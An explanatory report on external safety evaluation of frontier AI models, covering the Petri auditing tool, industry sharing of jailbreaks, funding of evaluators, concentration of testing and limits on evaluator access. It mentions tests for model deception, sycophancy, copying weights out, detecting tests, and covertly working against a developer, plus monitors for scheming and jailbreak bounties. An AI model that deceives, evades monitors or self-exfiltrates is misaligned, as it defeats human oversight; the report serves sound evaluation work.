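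In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for the kind of automated auditing it had used on OpenAI's models. The user supplies scenarios, an auditor model acts them out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's first tests with Petri covered 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. The UK AI Security Institute tried an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of its testing of whether models would sabotage AI research.

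In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that the tool would be independent of any lab and others in the industry would see its results as neutral. Rivals have less reason to distrust scores from software that Anthropic doesn't control, but the transfer alone doesn't make the scores comparable, because they depend heavily on which scenarios the tester picks. Bowman and colleagues warned in 2025 that their own absolute numbers were meaningless for this reason.

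The third version of Petri, released with the transfer, addresses some of the problems Anthropic had when it tested OpenAI's models. Users can now change the auditor and the model under test separately. An add-on called Dish runs the test with the instructions and surrounding software the model has in real use. Dish is mainly meant to stop the model from noticing that it is being tested, but it should also help testers who don't know how a rival's model normally works.

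Petri and the blackmail scenarios are tests of behaviour. SHADE-Arena measures a capability, but its contents would not teach anyone to make a weapon.

### The Forum's private channel

Developers share more hazardous material through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

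Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety purposes, which include informing their own evaluations and red-teaming, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, if one company finds a jailbreak that gets past its filters, a competitor can try the same jailbreak on its own model.

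By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. It said in May that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements across member firms, but gave no examples that an outsider could check. The agreement isn't public, and a contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, complained that this made it impossible to find out whether or how members enforce it.

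### What limits the help

The same contributor suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share a finding with other labs even if they would not approve its publication. Commercial secrecy still restricts what developers exchange in private. The Forum warns that members will share less if they fear losing a competitive advantage or being held liable, or if telling a competitor about a problem might also oblige them to report it to a regulator.

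Cross-testing carries another commercial risk because the tester collects many of the model's answers. A company can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers to copy some of its abilities, a practice called distillation. The draft OpenAI–Anthropic deal includes a promise not to keep data, which would help to prevent this. Leaving unreleased models out of the tests protects product plans, but the rival's findings then arrive after the public already has the model.

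Competition law may be another obstacle, since companies that coordinate with rivals can be accused of collusion. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked Congress on the Forum's behalf for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Amodei has gone further and called for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The same article quoted Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption.

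Sharing tests and jailbreaks is probably safe under existing antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by US regulators that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement does not necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. A deal to test each other's models before launch might come close to such an agreement, because each company would learn the other's schedule and a bad result could delay a product. In November 2026, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* were still debating whether an agreement to slow or coordinate releases for safety needs special protection. A Senate bill would exempt from antitrust law some sharing of information about cyber threats, biological threats and loss of control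 over AI systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a report that this bill has become part of the annual defence bill.

A good set of questions about where weapon-makers get stuck, unlike a test of flattery, would be unsafe to publish even with a waiver and complete goodwill between companies. The Forum says some of the resources it plans to develop will be too sensitive for public release. In May 2026 it was still sharing only among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants to try sharing with other frontier companies next. Developers outside the group can download Petri today, but they can't get the members' jailbreak collections through the Forum.

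## How do new outside evaluators get money and resources?

Even with free tools such as Petri, a new evaluator has to hire specialists, rent computing power and secure its machines before a developer will trust it with an unreleased model. It may earn nothing in the meantime. Developers have supplied some of the money, both individually and through a shared fund. The rest has come from foundations, private donors, governments and, more recently, venture capital. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that evaluators still lack "a viable business model".

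The sums range from a few hours' pay to a billion dollars. For scale, if one researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing power and office space, a team of ten needs $3 million a year.

### Anthropic's call for new tests

In July 2024, a year after it offered to support new evaluation organisations, Anthropic invited outsiders to propose tests that it would pay for. It thought existing cyber tests were often too simple or had solutions anyone could find online, so it asked for new puzzles covering the stages of a real attack, from finding a flaw in software to moving through the victim's network. Applicants who proposed tests on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to consider which steps actually hold attackers up. Tests of autonomy could compare a model with junior, median or expert research engineers, or check whether it could acquire money or copy its own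 weights out of the company. For other threats to national security, applicants had to work out for themselves how someone might misuse a model and how to measure it.

Anthropic also offered to pay for tools. Few people understand both a dangerous subject and programming, so it wanted a platform that would let subject experts, such as virologists, build tests without writing code. For uplift trials, it wanted networks of participants motivated enough to finish the tasks.

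Anthropic told applicants that it preferred tests with 1,000 or 10,000 questions to tests with 100, but advised them to start with one to five, run a model on them and read the transcripts, because they would often find that the test was too easy or measured the wrong thing. It wanted a high score to convince experts that the model could cause a major incident, but admitted that most of the time, when a model had scored highly on a test, experts had decided that the score was not enough to worry them. A new organisation could therefore deliver the test it had promised without establishing whether a model was that dangerous.

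Anthropic's team chose among the proposals as they came in, and the company offered "a range of funding options" but announced no sums. Successful applicants could consult its red-teamers and other specialists while they revised their tests. According to the application page, as reported by The Stack, a successful applicant would build a pilot version in a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Such a letter is not normally a binding order, so a small company would still carry some risk. But applicants could distribute their tests or sell them to others, including governments and other labs. This would let a new company recover its costs from several customers, and would get the tests to Anthropic's competitors.

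Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of who received money through the call or how much, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluators the call helped to start, or whether any of their tests changed a decision about a model. The call evidently did not settle how to pay for this work, because two years later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was still "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

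### The deal with Accenture

Anthropic made that admission on 18 September 2026, while announcing a far larger commitment, a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards, and its staff will work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators. Amodei had promised to bring in such evaluators in an essay six days before the announcement.

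If Anthropic spread its $1 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $200 million a year, enough for more than 600 researchers at the cost per researcher used above. But Anthropic only expects to invest this money, which is a weaker commitment than a signed budget, and building capacity could include much more than testing Claude.

Anthropic made its 2023 offer to new organisations, whereas Accenture is an established firm that can invest a billion dollars of its own. The partnership is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can take on more evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. In the long term, it wants evaluators to be funded from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture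 for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Evaluators that already have money can get other resources from Anthropic. In October 2026, the company gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR planned to fund the work itself. The hardware and office space were inexpensive, but only Anthropic could provide access to its internal systems.

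### Paid testing and free model use

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, which took applications until December 2023, paid experts for the time they spent on its projects rather than for finished tests. OpenAI (2023) invited experts from more than two dozen fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and child safety. It looked for people from a range of countries and backgrounds who had relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it didn't require experience with AI. OpenAI would call on the members who suited each project. They worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely.

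Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network might work as little as five to ten hours a year. At that rate OpenAI would need 15 to 30 members to match the 150 expert hours in Anthropic's biology project, and none of them would get the long practice with a model that Anthropic recommended. The network could give a virologist some income and a first experience of red-teaming, but few people could start an organisation with only that. OpenAI chose each project and decided whom to ask. Researchers who wanted to choose their own questions could apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which gave them credits for using its products.

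OpenAI also commissions work from outside organisations. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes, among other work, independent evaluations in which outside teams apply their own methods to a model before release. For GPT-5, these included METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete and a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

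In methodology reviews, outsiders check OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI asked for one before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, which would let anyone fine-tune them. It had fine-tuned one of the models to estimate the worst an attacker could do. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others. A small group with good researchers but little computing power could do this kind of review long before it could run a large test itself.

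OpenAI also asks subject experts to probe models directly. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel tried its own biological scenarios on a version that answered any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used these scores in its pre-release assessment.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by covering some of the cost of using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR does not accept compensation for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Without free tokens, an evaluator that repeatedly ran agents on long tasks would have to pay the developer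 a lot of money to test the developer's models.

OpenAI's contracts also limit how an evaluator can use its work afterwards. In the excerpts OpenAI published, the evaluator either keeps the right to use what it produced or receives a licence to use it, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the work. In both cases, the evaluator may use the work for research, teaching and academic publication but not commercially, and needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. A start-up that wrote a new hacking test under these terms could not sell it to another lab, whereas Anthropic's 2024 terms would have allowed that. OpenAI's fee would therefore have to cover the whole cost of the test. The restriction applies to work done under the contract, so an evaluator would presumably keep the rights to a test it had already finished.

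Individuals can also compete for prizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. OpenAI vetted the applicants and put their findings under a non-disclosure agreement. It could give smaller awards for partial success, but testers who found nothing were not entitled to payment. For someone with a one-in-twenty chance of winning, the main prize would be worth $1,250 on average, which is less than two days' pay at the rate used above.

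### The industry's shared fund

Developers have also pooled money with philanthropists in the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the Forum's four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as supporters. The philanthropic money came from Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. Amazon and Meta are also Forum members but are not listed. They may still benefit from the research, like the developers in the earlier example that used a shared test without paying for it.

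By the measure above, the roughly $10 million the fund had when it started in October 2023 would pay for a team of ten for just over three years. The companies contributed only part of that money.

The Meridian Institute (not the Meridian Labs that took over Petri) ran the AI Safety Fund independently at first. In April 2024 it began awarding grants to groups it had approached, for new methods of testing frontier models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the results would be public and the fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. A grantee therefore couldn't use the money to test a model before its release, even if the developer offered access.

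The fund later invited open applications for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. This call closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum named the recipients in December 2025, though some may have received their money sooner. The Meridian Institute had announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so an industry body that the largest developers belong to now controls grants for testing their models.

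Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each, which is enough to pay one researcher for a year and a half. Several projects are close to what Anthropic asked for in 2024. SecureBio is building tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools, and Faculty is automating red-teaming for biological risks. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch scheming, which are closer to safeguards than to capability tests.

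The Forum plans to use the rest of its fund for narrow projects on urgent problems. More than half of the original $10 million or so may already be gone, since the second group of grants alone took about half. A fund of this size can pay for particular tests, but it is probably too small to support even one organisation of METR's size for long.

### Foundations and private donors

METR got its first large institutional funding from philanthropists. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a METR and RAND project to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and use them to monitor AI systems. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That would fund a team of ten for more than five years.

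The money came about a year and a half after OpenAI published METR's first tests of GPT-4. METR's pilots with the companies gave it something to show donors: a track record, which a new group would not have.

METR has since raised much more. Its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes testing autonomous capabilities, assessing developers' risks and investigating incidents. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR's tax filing shows for 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. The 2024 total is also smaller than METR's $17 million share of the Audacious award, so it can't include that whole share.

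METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so by the yardstick above it would spend less than $15 million a year, and $71 million would last nearly five years. But it has to compete for researchers with the companies it tests. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, complained of AI companies' "skyrocketing" pay and wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). If METR has to match that pay, the same donation will fund fewer years of work.

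METR also now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs. Barnes had previously written that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current policy excludes donors who understand the subject and may have become rich from it. METR says that independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research.

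A foundation can give an evaluator that freedom but not access to unreleased models. METR has to negotiate that access with each developer, however much money it has raised.

### Government grants and contracts

As far as the public record shows, governments have given outside evaluators smaller sums. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also has a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models, to help with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The contract provides a small part of METR's income. Under such a contract, the government chooses the problem, whereas METR's donors mostly let METR choose.

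The UK institute has also awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). More than 800 teams applied, so about one in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was £450,000. The grants are for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many of the projects are in fields such as mathematics and economics. The research may produce ideas that evaluators can use, but the grants don't pay for red-teaming a particular model.

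Government money would suit Anthropic's long-term plan, because a public agency has no product launch to protect. But an agency can change its priorities after an election, which would be a risk for an evaluator whose main customer is one government.

### Venture capital

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies they expect to grow quickly, so they will only support an evaluator that can sell something. Vals AI, a start-up founded in 2024, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Inc. Russia reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Vals's revenue had grown eightfold compared with 2025. Vals started the year with eight employees and had about 30 by October, according to CNBC.

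Developers pay Vals to test their models. Rayan Krishnan, its chief executive, compares this to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The developers learn where their models are weak, and other businesses use the results to decide which model to buy. But the College Board has millions of customers and can disappoint any one of them without much risk, while only a few companies make frontier models. With so few customers, any group that charges developers may find it hard to stay honest, however it raised its first money.

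Vals keeps its test materials private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. This protects the value of both the results and the company, since a test anyone could download would be hard to sell. AI Safety Fund grantees, by contrast, accept money on the understanding that their results will be public.

Vals's main business is testing how well models do work in law, finance and software, for customers who want to know which model does the job best. It also tests for risks in cybersecurity and biology, and has started a programme for US federal agencies. A business choosing accounting software has little reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help make a pathogen, so an evaluator that did only frontier red-teaming would need to get its income from developers, governments and perhaps insurers.

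### Speed, size and control

The table compares the largest or clearest example of each source of money. Anthropic did not publish a total for its 2024 call, nor did OpenAI for its testing contracts.

| Source of money | Known size | Speed | What the payer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 call | No figure published | Pilot in a few weeks after selection | Subject, choice of applicants, decision to buy |
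| Anthropic and Accenture | At least $1 billion expected from each over five years | Announced six days after Amodei's promise | Choice of evaluator and terms of access |
| OpenAI's paid testing | No figure published, except a $25,000 prize | Depends on OpenAI's projects and releases | Project, access, approval of publications |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total | About 11 months from deadline to announcement in 2025 | Subject and choice of grantees |
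| Philanthropy for METR | $17 million in 2024, $71 million in commitments in 2026 | First large award about 18 months after its GPT-4 tests | Broad purpose of the gift |
| UK alignment grants | £27 million for 60 projects | No timetable published | Subject and choice of grantees |
| Venture capital for Vals AI | $40 million | About two years after the company began | A share of the company and pressure to grow |

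Developers can move fastest, since they can pay an evaluator and give it a model in the same agreement, but they also keep the most control over the work. Donors have given METR large sums with much more freedom, but METR first had to build a reputation, which it did partly with models and credits from developers. Venture investors also provide large sums and set fairly few conditions on any single test, but they favour tests that ordinary businesses will pay for.

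A small grant can still be useful to a group that developers already know. Faculty and SecureBio, two of the fund's 11 grantees in 2025, were working with Anthropic by late 2026. Faculty now leads the Accenture partnership, and SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The grants may not have contributed to this work, since OpenAI had already used SecureBio's virology test on GPT-5 before the Forum announced the awards.

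## Who runs the tests now, and how concentrated is the work?

Developers still do most of the testing themselves, and the same few outside groups work for one developer after another. SecureBio and METR, for example, have each worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, contains the most direct count.

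### Counting the evaluations

The researchers went through 75 public system cards, matched each evaluation cited in them to the organisation behind it, and then looked for that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, about 353 (68%) were the developers' own and about 166 came from outside. The average card cited about seven evaluations, roughly two of them external.

This method counts every evaluation equally, whether it is a multiple-choice test that a computer finishes in an hour or an investigation that takes several researchers a month. If outsiders tend to do the longer evaluations, they do more than 32% of the work. But developers may also repeat their own tests many times during training and report only the final run, in which case the count would understate their work.

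Some evaluations are also hard to classify as internal or external. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from January 2025, notes that developing an evaluation and conducting it are sometimes hard to separate. If a biosecurity group writes the questions and the developer runs them on its own model, the expertise comes from outside, but the developer controls the elicitation. Anyone counting evaluations has to choose one category for it.

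The ICML researchers found that some outside evaluators take money from the developers they help to evaluate. They also found that the funding comes mostly from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some concentration would appear even if funders picked evaluators at random. For example, if 40 grants were divided at random among ten funders, each funder would make four on average, but the three most active would typically make nearly half of the grants.

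The actual funding was probably too lopsided to be an accident of small numbers. But donors don't choose at random. Few foundations are interested in testing AI models, and those that are will appear repeatedly, so the result is weak evidence of a problem.

The worry is that evaluators would struggle to replace a donor as large as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), because they have few other sources of money. A 2026 forum post, *ai safety funder bulletin*, calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in AI safety "by far". Most of the funder's money comes from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

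Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs tests of AI ability, shows how closely the field is connected. It developed FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI, and later used it to evaluate one of Google DeepMind's systems for that company. It has also worked for METR and the European AI Office. Epoch publishes a list of these engagements but may leave out any worth less than $30,000.

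The ICML researchers could map only the links that evaluators and funders disclose. System cards are also incomplete. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, or use them without naming them. Developers may also leave out some of their internal tests, so the true internal share could be higher or lower than 68%.

System cards may also miss work that outsiders do without the developer's involvement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML study, compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Anyone with a customer account can test a released model for bias, but much of the testing for weapons-related capabilities needs the developer's cooperation. System cards are therefore probably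 a better guide to who tests for dangerous capabilities than to who tests AI in general.

### Who tests for which danger

Outside evaluators mostly specialise. In biology, a recurring name is SecureBio, which helped write several of the tests Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The unofficial system card digest *SecureBio* describes these tests. SecureBio developed one set of long tasks with the consulting firm Deloitte and the scientific contractor Signature Science. In these tasks, the model worked as an agent and had to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Another test was a multiple-choice virology exam with images. In a third, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus but still pass the screening for dangerous sequences used by companies that make DNA to order.

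Anthropic left out a fourth SecureBio test, an automated one on creative biology, because it thought its expert red-teaming had superseded the test. In 2023 the company had hoped to do the reverse and turn its experts' knowledge into automated tests.

Hacking is easier to test automatically, because a program can often check whether the model got into its target. The UK AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, from apprentice level to expert tasks that can require ten years of experience. Irregular, a security company, also tests models for hacking ability. The institute answers to a government and can report trends across the industry, while what a company hired by developers can publish depends more on its contracts.

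METR is the main outside group testing models for autonomy. Elizabeth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded it partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR had 20 employees in March 2024 and still has fewer than 50. Six of them, more than a tenth of the staff, have been working inside Anthropic.

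METR has also moved beyond measuring autonomy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with outside groups that OpenAI announced in November 2026. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. It will publish what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is more like that of extra staff than an independent checker.

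All four agreements deal with how models behave and whether OpenAI can control them, and none is mainly about biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI calls this a first phase and may add other specialists, but for now its most ambitious outside work covers only some of the dangers its models could pose.

CNBC describes METR, Apollo and Transluce as part of "a handful of small third-party groups", most of them non-profits. Several of these groups also work together on standards. The field is so small that most of the people who know enough to write the standards will also have to follow them. METR, Transluce and RAND were among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum when it launched in December 2025. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, also works at Transluce. The Forum's first standard sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for evaluations.

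Some subjects have hardly any outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 focused on what models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do. Evaluators paid little attention to a company's safety culture, how it makes decisions about risk, or the controls around a model. They usually looked at a model once, although developers often change a system after release. An outside group can therefore be right about the model it tested but give a misleading picture of the company if a riskier version is in use internally or for a particular customer.

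Developers also influence which risks get attention. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that working on the companies' terms encourages a narrow view of what independent evaluation is for. The specialists cover the dangers that developers write about in their own safety policies, probably both because those are the worst dangers and because developers will provide models for testing them. Only an evaluator with its own access and money could find out what the current arrangement misses.

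### What governments add

Governments can use classified knowledge, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did when it tested Claude. A state institute can also test many companies' models for years with the same methods. The UK institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. A developer can track its own models this way, but would find it harder to include its rivals' unreleased ones. The institute also found that the strength of safeguards varied between companies.

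To add capacity, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, agreed in February 2025 to develop evaluations with Scale AI, a private company that would run them. A developer of any size could test its model once with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. The January 2025 paper on who should develop evaluations distinguishes four approaches: governments can develop them themselves, work with a contractor, give grants to third parties, or leave the work to AI companies. The Scale arrangement is an example of the second.

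Scale argued that without such partnerships governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, at great cost. Scale had a commercial interest in this argument, but the arrangement could help small developers that no specialist group has time for. It was less obviously useful for frontier red-teaming. Scale's examples of what the tests might cover were mathematics, reasoning and coding, which don't require secret knowledge. Its lab had worked on hazardous biology and cyber questions before, and its researchers later helped run the 2026 trial with novices, but in the announcement Scale didn't promise tests of that kind or name any developer that had agreed to take part.

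The European AI Office also depends on outside groups, and private donors pay for some of their work. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, has funded two projects on whether AI models manipulate people. In one, FAR.AI is developing evaluations for a consortium that works for the office. In the other, Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force meant to give the office metrics it needed before an August enforcement deadline.

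Even the larger state institutes share some fragile tools. Staff at UK AISI and US CAISI use a public library of tests called Inspect Evals, and some users run its tests before a model's release. The library's maintainers wrote in a funding appeal, *inspect evals*, that they expected to have less than 66% of the engineering time they considered the bare minimum, and that many of the tests were not originally designed for such high-stakes use. The maintainers have a reason to stress what they lack when asking for money, but a bug in a shared test could still mislead evaluators in both countries.

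### Developers that publish no tests

The specialists and state institutes do most of their work with a few cooperative developers. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, which it claimed was only slightly behind the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the model's system card did not mention any safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have done tests without publishing them, but outsiders had no way to know.

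DeepSeek published V3.2's weights, so anyone could remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek could no longer recall it if a later test found something dangerous. Transformer compares this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that, it turned out after release, could produce child sexual abuse material. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is no longer officially available, but copies still circulate. Transformer said V3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

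V3.2 is no longer DeepSeek's newest model, and its system card can't show what the company has done for later ones. In September 2026, executives of the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it.

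Companies other than DeepSeek also had gaps. Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025) reported on an index in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers and found that some lacked independent evaluation. Grades ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to a D− for Alibaba Cloud, but the index covered much more than outside testing, so a low grade alone does not mean that a company never tested its models.

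These companies make the ICML figures harder to interpret. A system card that cites no evaluations adds nothing to the 519 evaluations counted, and a developer that publishes no card isn't included at all. The finding that 32% of evaluations were not internal therefore covers only the testing that developers chose to report, and it probably makes the industry look more open to outsiders than it is.

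### Countries without an evaluator

Ten state institutes belong to an international network that tests models together. Nine represent individual countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), and the tenth is the European AI Office. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members. Countries outside the network may have their own evaluators, but they don't take part in these joint tests.

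Membership doesn't guarantee a chance to run the models either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the network's three published exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025. The US missed the last one. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the European AI Office ran some in the third.

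Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. In the second, which Singapore led, Kenyan staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and Canada did similar work on Cantonese and Farsi, but Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform. In the third, Kenya wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the lead institute ran the tasks. Only one other institute outside the leading group contributed new tasks. Canada is a wealthy country, so a lack of national wealth can't fully explain why neither country has a documented run. The published reports don't show whether either wanted to do more.

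This division of labour may have affected the results. Automatic scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network to check the Telugu and Hindi scores, and Kenya, which was best placed to spot wrong Kiswahili scores, did not control the tools that produced them. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division caused the errors, which could instead reflect how little text in these languages the scoring models had learned from.

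Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects about Africa. African teams were highly independent in only two of them, and in both they controlled the design of the tests as well as the computers and money. The researchers admit that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

A lack of expensive hardware did not always prevent testing. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for its study of speech recognition, and a team in South Africa tested how well models recognise sentiment without outside funding. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but African institutions neither designed the study nor analysed its results. These studies tested ordinary performance, and such tests are much cheaper than having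 a model attempt a long cyberattack.

All 12 projects relied on temporary resources such as grants and free credits. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. None of the projects that tested existing models' performance had documented access to them before release, so their results came too late to influence the developers' release decisions.

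## How much are outside evaluators allowed to see?

Evaluators who get a model before release can still miss a dangerous ability if their version refuses to answer, they have only a few days to test it, or they know too little about how the developer trained and tested it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false negative. Limited access can also produce false positives, where evaluators overestimate the danger because they had no time to rerun a doubtful test. A developer has a commercial reason to help correct a false positive, but a false negative lets it release the model on schedule.

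When a model refuses a dangerous question, an evaluator with a customer account can't tell whether the model knows the answer. The refusal could come from the model's training, a separate filter or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). An evaluator can rule out most of these causes by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. It also helps to read the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes to work through a problem before answering, because the right answer sometimes appears there but not in the reply.

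Evaluators can also miss dangerous answers that a model gives only rarely. Suppose a model gives a complete and correct answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask roughly 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Customer accounts often limit the number of requests, which can prevent an evaluator from asking that many times.

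A model's log-probabilities show how likely it was to choose each possible next word. An evaluator who can see them can combine them to calculate how likely a particular answer is, without having to sample responses until that answer appears. This works best for multiple-choice questions, because a model can word a long explanation in many ways, each with its own probability.

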